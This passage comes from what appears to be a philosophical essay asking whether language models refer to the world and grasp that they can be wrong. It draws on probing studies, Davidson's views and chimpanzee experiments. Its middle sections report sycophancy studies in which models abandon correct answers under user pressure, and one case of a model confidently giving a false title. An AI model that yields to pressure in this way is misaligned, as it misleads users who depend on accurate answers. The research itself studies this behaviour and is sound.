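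Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, checked that inference with a control. He reran the analysis on static word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed once from the company a word keeps in a body of text. They stay the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, so that two towns with the same name had different vectors. These are his results for the places and people that have such an entry vector:

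| | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama-2 is clearly better at placing towns, but the simple vectors also do fairly well. A high R² also requires less than a map. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed that country's average position, would score 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between true latitude and the latitude predicted from Llama-2 was only 0.35, though that is much better than the 0.06 for averaged word vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse on that continent than guessing its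 average position would have.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry the signal. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words gives a coordinate. He concludes only that a successful probe can't distinguish an internal map from word associations, not that language models have no such map.

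Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations contain so much geography. They found that how often two places, years or months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × P(*j*) × *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the probabilities of finding each word at all, and *C* depends only on the distance. A proof shows that word vectors learned from such statistics arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that a linear probe can recover positions from them. The predicted arrangements also matched those inside large language models.

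They then removed every instance of one month appearing near another from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

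Barenholtz traces the map to which words appear together, and Karkada and colleagues trace those patterns to seasons and distances. Both can be right. Seasons and distances each explain a huge number of word pairings at once, which is a reason to think the vectors track them, but they affect the vectors only through the text. The mathematics in Karkada and colleagues' paper also gives a reason for some caution about the missing continents. If the model represents places on a curved surface, a linear formula fitted to four continents may fail on a fifth even when the surface is accurate.

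### Changing the state

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) therefore says that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system can use the information. Using it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances vary a little, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to someone using the map to find a street.

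To check these conditions, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes to fit. The network trained on Othello moves passed this test, since its predictions of legal moves changed to match when researchers altered its record of a square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network trained on random games based its predictions only on the squares that made a move legal, while one trained on games between experts used much more of the board, as experts do when choosing a move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found similar internal boards in larger and more recent language models.

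These results don't help much with the question of cows. A computer generated the random games, so no board or pieces lay behind them. The position follows from the list of moves and the rules, so we could call it a fact about the text as easily as a fact about a board. A cow's illness doesn't follow from a list of sentences in this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* also warns that a model that tracks a small world with fixed rules may not be able to track the wider one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites 2024 research in which such internal models proved fragile when the structure of the problem changed.

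### Pictures and captions

A model trained only on images and a model trained only on text make a more interesting pair than two language models. A cow affects the image model through cameras and the language model through writers, so the nearest cause the two models share may be the cow itself. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that such models represent things more similarly as they improve because both are learning about the same world.

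Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched:

agreement = (number of neighbours in both lists) ÷ 10

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. An image model paired with a language model scored 0.135 on average, compared with about 0.01 by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with these larger collections. In a small collection, the most similar item to a picture of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about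 the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement held steady, so the two kinds of model share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer agreed better with image models, at least when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. With careful captions written by people, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with an image model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length. The best pairs of an image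 model and a language model scored a little above 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so they haven't answered the objection about larger collections.

The measurements also depend on how captions are handled. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a very small language model matched image models better than much larger ones did when each picture had a single caption. After a correction for the quirks of individual captions, it fell behind one family of larger models.

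On present evidence, image models and language models both group cows with horses rather than with lorries, but they arrange the cows differently. Even if the fine detail in a language model comes from text, as a follower of Davidson might say, that doesn't make text the subject of the model's words. A butcher and a painter would sort a herd differently and still be talking about the same cows. The broad similarity gives the defender evidence that the two language models could not, because neither the image model nor the language model got it from the other's training data. But it shows only that the two systems group things alike, since neither responds to the other.

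### One structure, several subjects

Even if a model's internal states matched the structure of the world perfectly, they could still fit more than one subject. For example, the months can be arranged in a circle. If we relabel each month as the next, every distance on the circle stays the same, so we can't tell from the distances which point is January. The hours on a clock face would fit just as well. In practice, the link between "December" and "ski" rules out most of these alternatives, but only if something already connects "ski" with skiing.

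If people on a distant planet had written exactly the same text as ours, but about animals that only look like cows, engineers there would get a model with the same weights. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both planets, so no study of a model's internal states could show that its "cow" is about our animals rather than theirs. The best response for someone who holds that our model's "cow" is about cows is that the word's history determines which animals it stands for, as in Koch's account of inherited reference, while the model's internal structure shows that it has learned a good deal about them.

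This division also fits with people's ability to refer to places they can't locate. A student who thinks Timbuktu is in India has a false belief about Timbuktu. Probes of Llama-2 put half of the places in Barenholtz's test more than 758 kilometres from where they are, but that is no reason to think the model's word for a town refers to whatever is at the spot the probe picks out. An accurate internal map wouldn't settle what the model's words refer to either, because the model might use a name correctly without drawing on the map.

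### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill think this focus on reference is a mistake. They hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Their main example is a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, or scent stamps for intelligent ants. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so they argue that the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. A stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When people began to pay by credit card, everyone understood at once that they could buy stamps that way, because the concept of a stamp changed along with the concept of payment.

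They add that "justice" has no object anyone could point to, and that people can reason about perpetual motion machines although none could exist. Most people can't say what forces and masses ultimately are, but they still mean something by *f* = *ma*. Reference is therefore "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role. A language model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

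Davidson agreed that nobody could have the concept of a snake without many related beliefs, and he didn't require each word to have a single correct interpretation. But he held that at least some words must be tied to the world, because he thought our first sentences, such as "Doggie" and "Fire", get their content from what causes us to hold them true. In "Epistemology Externalized", he adds that if nothing systematically caused such responses, they would have no content to be mistaken about. If no concepts are tied to anything, nobody can learn from the relations among them what would make a thought true.

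The examples support Piantadosi and Hill only up to a point. Someone can understand "perpetual motion machine" without having met one because she has met machines and seen things move. The stamp example explains one word using "pay", "letter" and "deliver", which people learn partly by paying for things and getting letters. So the examples show that many words don't need a referent of their own, and Davidson could accept that. Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relations allows someone to determine what a word refers to. The distant planet is a counterexample for "cow", but they allow that reference matters for some concepts, and "cow" is presumably one of them. Their view makes it easier to say that a model grasps something about cows, but leaves open what connects that grasp with the animals.

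### Results that would favour each side

Experiments could still tell us more about whether a model's states follow the text or the things the text describes. The best test cases are those where a common claim in the text is false. Suppose many writers say that one town lies north of another when it lies south, while bus timetables and weather reports in the same collection imply the correct location. If the state that controls the model's answers places the town to the south, that is good evidence that the state tracks the town. If it places the town to the north, that is weaker evidence that the state follows the text, because a person who believed the same writers would also be wrong about the town while still thinking about it.

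Researchers could also change a town's position inside the model, as they changed a square on the Othello board, and then ask for the driving time from Paris, the weather in January, or a program that calculates the distance to Rome. They could repeat the questions in another language. If all the answers shifted to fit the new position, the model would be using one map for many purposes, which is the robust behaviour that Yetman's conditions require. If the change affected only the phrases that usually accompany the town's name, word associations would be the better explanation.

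A strict follower of Davidson could accept even the best of these results and still deny that the model's words are about towns or cows, because a copy of the model created accidentally by lightning would pass every test with no history of learning. To persuade this follower, someone would have to show that a history of learning from other people's words can make a model's words be about things, which Davidson thought only interaction with the things themselves could do. No measurement of a model's internal states is relevant to that question.

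## Whether a model grasps that it can be wrong

Davidson held that a thinker must grasp that it can be wrong, as well as have a history of dealings with things such as cows or gazelles. He denied that a lioness thinks, though she hunts gazelles all her life, because he thought she lacks it. He described two signs of this grasp. One is surprise at finding that a belief was false. The other is a willingness to change your mind because of further observations rather than because other people disagree. Researchers have tested language models for behaviour close to both signs, and chimpanzees for the second.

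### Being startled and being surprised

Language models are constantly surprised in one technical sense, because engineers use pretraining to reduce a measure of error that information theorists call "surprisal". But a number that rises when something unlikely happens is closer to what Davidson called being startled than to surprise. Surprise also involves comparing what one believed with what is so, as the woman does when she finds no coin in her pocket.

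A programming agent can appear to grasp that it was wrong. Suppose it writes a program to sort a farmer's milk records, states that the program will work, runs it and gets an error message. It may then write that it had assumed every record had a date, that three records have none, and that it was wrong. This response identifies an earlier belief as false and explains the mistake. But programmers have often written such sentences in the text that models learn from, so we need other evidence that the agent grasps its mistake.

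A model's former belief is also hard to identify. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed each model advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. In half the conditions they replaced the model's first answer with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the first one, and 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't. When the first answer is hidden, the model has nothing to compare its new answer with, so it is just answering again. Counting changed answers therefore exaggerates how often a model has found one of its own beliefs to be false.

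### Belief and fact

Anyone who can be surprised in Davidson's sense must be able to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this in *Belief in the Machine*. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

The journal version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the question was about what Mary believes, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent for false beliefs. This suggests that they can distinguish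 believing something from being right about it, since a model that couldn't should have failed the questions about Mary too.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, have since explained most of the failure. They gave ten open models the same task with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". The accuracy gap between true and false claims was 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" and 28 for "I believe", and it reversed for "I seriously doubt". When the models checked in their written reasoning whether the claim was true, they answered 25.1 per cent of the questions about false claims correctly, compared with 75.8 per cent when they didn't. When Nguyen and Salim instructed the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over four expressions of belief.

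So the models had mostly been answering a different question, about X itself. This removes the best evidence that they can't tell belief from fact. But a person would hardly need the instruction, and a speaker who firmly grasped the distinction shouldn't lose it when "believe" is changed to "vaguely remember".

Tests of whether a system can work with someone else's false belief seem to support the same conclusion. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) required models to bring about beliefs in others through planning and action, which is harder to do by repeating familiar phrases. On the false-belief tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as them, and two smaller Claude models from 2024 scored about 55 points below them. Davidson thought a single concept covers both other people's errors,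 which these tasks involve, and one's own, as in his coin example. But a system might handle other people's mistakes well and still miss its own.

### Giving way to pressure and to evidence

Davidson's other sign is changing your mind because of what you have observed, rather than because others disagree. Dropping a correct answer when a user objects, which researchers call sycophancy, seems to be the second kind of change. But a model that never changed its answer would also fail the test, so researchers need to measure both kinds of change together.

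Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this with four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. In a further version, the user presented the contents of the note as a personal opinion. These are the average rates over four sets of questions:

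| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given a note | Corrected it when the user claimed the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure alone more often than they corrected wrong ones on good evidence. Qwen3 came much closer to what Davidson described. On a set of mathematics problems, it gave up right answers 3.9 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 67.3 per cent.

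Larger current models give in far less on things they can check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer, or a one-sided view, for three turns in conversations with eight recent models. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7 per cent of those about logic puzzles that required combining many clues to refute it. Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, and when a model could solve it, the rate was 3.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. On the same hard puzzles, the two models' rates fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero.

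This is good evidence that these models don't simply go along with what others say when they can work out the answer. But it covers only half of Davidson's sign, because the user never offered evidence that should have changed the model's answer.

The contrast between evidence and disagreement is also less clear than Davidson's wording suggests, because another person's disagreement can be evidence. If a farmer thinks her cow has colic and a vet tells her it is bloat, she should probably change her mind before making any further observations. The important question is whether she gives the vet's word more weight than a passer-by's.

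Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models questions that each came with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The user's false claim had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. This counts against the idea that the models were only trying to please the user. They seem to have treated the claim as evidence and given it too much weight.

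Their comparison of two models shows why a low sycophancy score isn't enough. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user then suggested the correct answer. Across the whole set, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Sonnet 5's high figure doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' results for the same model, because this comparison used difficult academic questions and the suggestion was often right.

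Giving in to pressure and accepting correction may depend on some of the same mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small models to zero, chosen using only examples of sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while most of their other abilities were intact. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, its rate of yielding fell by about 33 percentage points, and its rate of correcting mistakes on good evidence fell by about 50. Training a model to resist pressure can therefore make it look more like someone who knows the difference between being right and being popular, without making it better at recognizing when it is wrong.

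Giving a model pictures doesn't remove the problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested how multimodal models respond when users press a wrong answer on them. On average, the models gave way 57.9 per cent of the time when the user just stated the answer, 45.1 per cent when the user appealed to an authority, and 39.8 per cent when the user said that other people agreed. Anyone weighing evidence should be moved more by an authority than by a bare assertion, but these models were moved less. So a chatbot's agreement that the animal in a photograph is a bison means little by itself.

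### A model's own mistakes

Someone who understands that she may be wrong usually has some idea of how likely it is. Researchers call a system calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Kumaran and colleagues also worked out how far a model's confidence ought to move when another adviser disagrees. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chooses A. The probability of B should become

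(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The models tended to lose too much confidence when the adviser disagreed, and gave disagreement more weight than agreement. But when they could see their own first answer, they became more confident in it and less likely to change it, even if the adviser had given no opinion.

Even good calibration would not show that a model has the concept of error. A weather program can give well-calibrated chances of rain without any idea that a forecast might be wrong. A model's fluent prose can also hide its uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that ChatGPT gave a precise but false title when asked about the dissertation of one of the paper's authors.

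Models also overlook mistakes in what they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output, and found that models often corrected the user's errors but not their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could evidently find the mistakes but often didn't check for them without a prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the blind spot to training text with few examples of writers correcting themselves. If that is right, whether a model catches its own mistakes depends partly on how often people catch theirs in its training text, as we would expect if it were imitating them.

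Researchers can also look for signs of truth and falsehood inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein are mainly interested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, which could carry information missing from its answers. Others have trained probes on towns and Othello boards. A researcher could train one on true and false statements, then check whether it still worked on new subjects and when the model gives in to a user.

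Such a probe might detect what people commonly say rather than what is true. Even a probe that detected truth perfectly would not show that the model has the concept of error, because the woman with the empty pocket needs to contrast the facts with what she believed about them. A better target would be a state that distinguishes false statements the model has endorsed from those it has only read, and that affects what the model does next.

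### Apes and mistaken beliefs

Davidson assumed that no animal grasps that a belief can be false. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues gave apes a test that psychologists had developed for infants too young to answer questions. The apes watched films in which a person saw where something was, left while it moved, and came back to look for it. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reports that the apes passed by looking in anticipation towards the place where the person would mistakenly search. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found that apes as a group also behaved differently towards people with true and false beliefs when given a chance to help them.

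Those experiments are about other people's mistakes. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues came closer to Davidson's second sign in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in 2025. They hid food in one of two places, gave a chimpanzee a clue to one of them and let it choose, then gave it a clue to the other and let it choose again. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the first clue was the weaker one. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes another experiment, in which the chimpanzees changed their minds less often when the researchers shook the same box a second time, which added no new information, than when the chimpanzees got a new kind of clue.

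*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes the most telling experiment, in which the researchers undermined a clue for 22 chimpanzees without offering a new one. After an animal had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which explained the noise, or a leaf, which didn't. In a visual version, the animal had seen what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture. In a further experiment, a rival made the opposite choice. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the rival had seen evidence than when only they had, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

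Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons reflectively means "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that the undermined clues provide evidence that chimpanzees do this. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that many animals respond to reasons without reflecting on them, and that even an amoeba is rational in some sense when it follows a chemical signal.

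### A description without beliefs

A follower of Davidson can describe all of these results without the concept of belief. An ape that looks where a mistaken person will search may have learned that people return to the place where they last saw something, a rule that doesn't involve belief. The chimpanzees could be keeping a running total of support for each box. A rattle adds to the total, a second identical rattle adds little, a stone cancels what the first rattle added, and a rival's choice counts only if the rival has looked.

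This account gets more complicated with each experiment. To cancel the right amount, the animal also has to keep track of which clue supported which box, and that is already something like having a reason. But the experiments don't test whether a chimpanzee that sees the stone registers only that the food is probably not in the box after all, or also that it was wrong to think the food was there. Only the second requires the concept of a belief, and the first is enough to explain the chimpanzee's new choice. Ludwig makes the same concession about the walker who mistakes a tree for a man.

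The running total also fits language models. Shapira and colleagues describe something very similar, a model that moves towards an answer according to the apparent reliability of whoever supports it. But unlike animals, models also talk about their mistakes. A chatbot can say that it was wrong to think the animal was a cow, and explain that the brown coat misled it. Davidson treated this ability to explain errors as the large and necessary step that animals never take.

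Davidson's followers will find it harder to deny that models grasp error than to deny that apes do. They can discount a chimpanzee's behaviour because chimpanzees have no language, but with a chatbot they have to discount the language too. They can argue that a chatbot's sentences come from people who did grasp the concept of error, and that a good enough imitation would include the apologies and explanations. But a child also learns to say "I was wrong" from other people. If imitation can explain any behaviour, no behaviour could show a grasp of error, and Davidson thought that behaviour does show it.

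What makes the words weak evidence in a model's case is how likely they would be without the concept. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio

P(the model says it was wrong, given that it grasps error) ÷ P(the model says it was wrong, given that it only imitates)

If the first probability were 0.95 and the second 0.90, the ratio would be about 1.06, and hearing the words should hardly change anyone's opinion. Chimpanzees have never read an apology, so this kind of imitation can't explain their choices. A useful test of a model therefore has to check for behaviour that imitation makes unlikely.

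### Tests that rely less on what a model says

One approach is to vary evidence and pressure separately. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, wrote four versions of each of 36 scenarios, with or without a relevant fact and with or without a person pushing for a conclusion. In a medical case, for instance, both the new fact and the person might favour giving antibiotics. The effect of evidence is then

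*E* = ½ × [(change due to the fact, without pressure) + (change due to the fact, with pressure)]

and they calculate the effect of pressure in the same way. The design reveals something that a simple count of concessions would hide. When Guo and Cui gave small models instructions meant to change how they responded to pressure, the models sometimes moved in the opposite direction to what the person wanted. That would look like independence in a sycophancy test, but it is still a response to the person and not to the facts.

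The stone experiment would also work well with an agent. Suppose an agent reads a thermometer, concludes that a barn is too cold for calves, and orders heaters. Later, among routine records, it finds a note that the thermometer was in a refrigerator that week. Nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong, and the note doesn't give the barn's real temperature. We could check whether the agent cancels the heaters, takes a new reading, and leaves its unrelated conclusions alone. In a control version, the note would mention a different thermometer. An agent would fail if it acted only when a message sounded like a correction.

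To test for surprise, we need a record of what the model accepted beforehand. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The aim is to reduce unjustified changes of mind, but the same record could show whether the agent later describes its earlier view correctly, which people often fail to do once they know the outcome. If an agent's program fails, the agent should search harder for the cause if it had been 90 per cent sure the program would work than if it had been 55 per cent sure. It should also revise any claims that depended on the program working. The researchers would have to hide the confidence figure from the agent during the search, since otherwise it could adjust its behaviour to fit the number.

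Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way of measuring a belief without relying on any single answer. They asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to predict a model's decisions from a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as its degree of belief:

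logit P(the model says yes to question *j*) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) means log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ describe how the model treats each question. For the most capable models, a number calculated from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking them correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. This supports the claim that the models have something like beliefs, but someone who rejects Davidson's second premise could accept that claim without concluding that the models have the concept of belief.

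The method could also help test whether a model grasps that it can be wrong. After giving a model new evidence, researchers could measure *z* again using bets and decisions that never mention mistakes, and separately ask the model whether it had changed its mind. If its reports matched the measured changes, including when it had kept its view under pressure, the words "I was wrong" would reflect something in the model. If it apologised just as readily when *z* had not changed, the words would only be a polite convention.

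A more direct test would be to train a model on text without apologies, corrections or sentences about what people wrongly believed, then give it tasks in which its predictions sometimes fail. If the model developed a way of marking its own earlier claims as false, and used it for new kinds of mistake, imitation would be a much weaker explanation. The filtering would be difficult because detective stories, laboratory reports and many other texts contain traces of the idea of error. These traces might preserve the idea, just as seasonal words like "ski" preserved the circle of months, so a model that passed might still have learned it from us.
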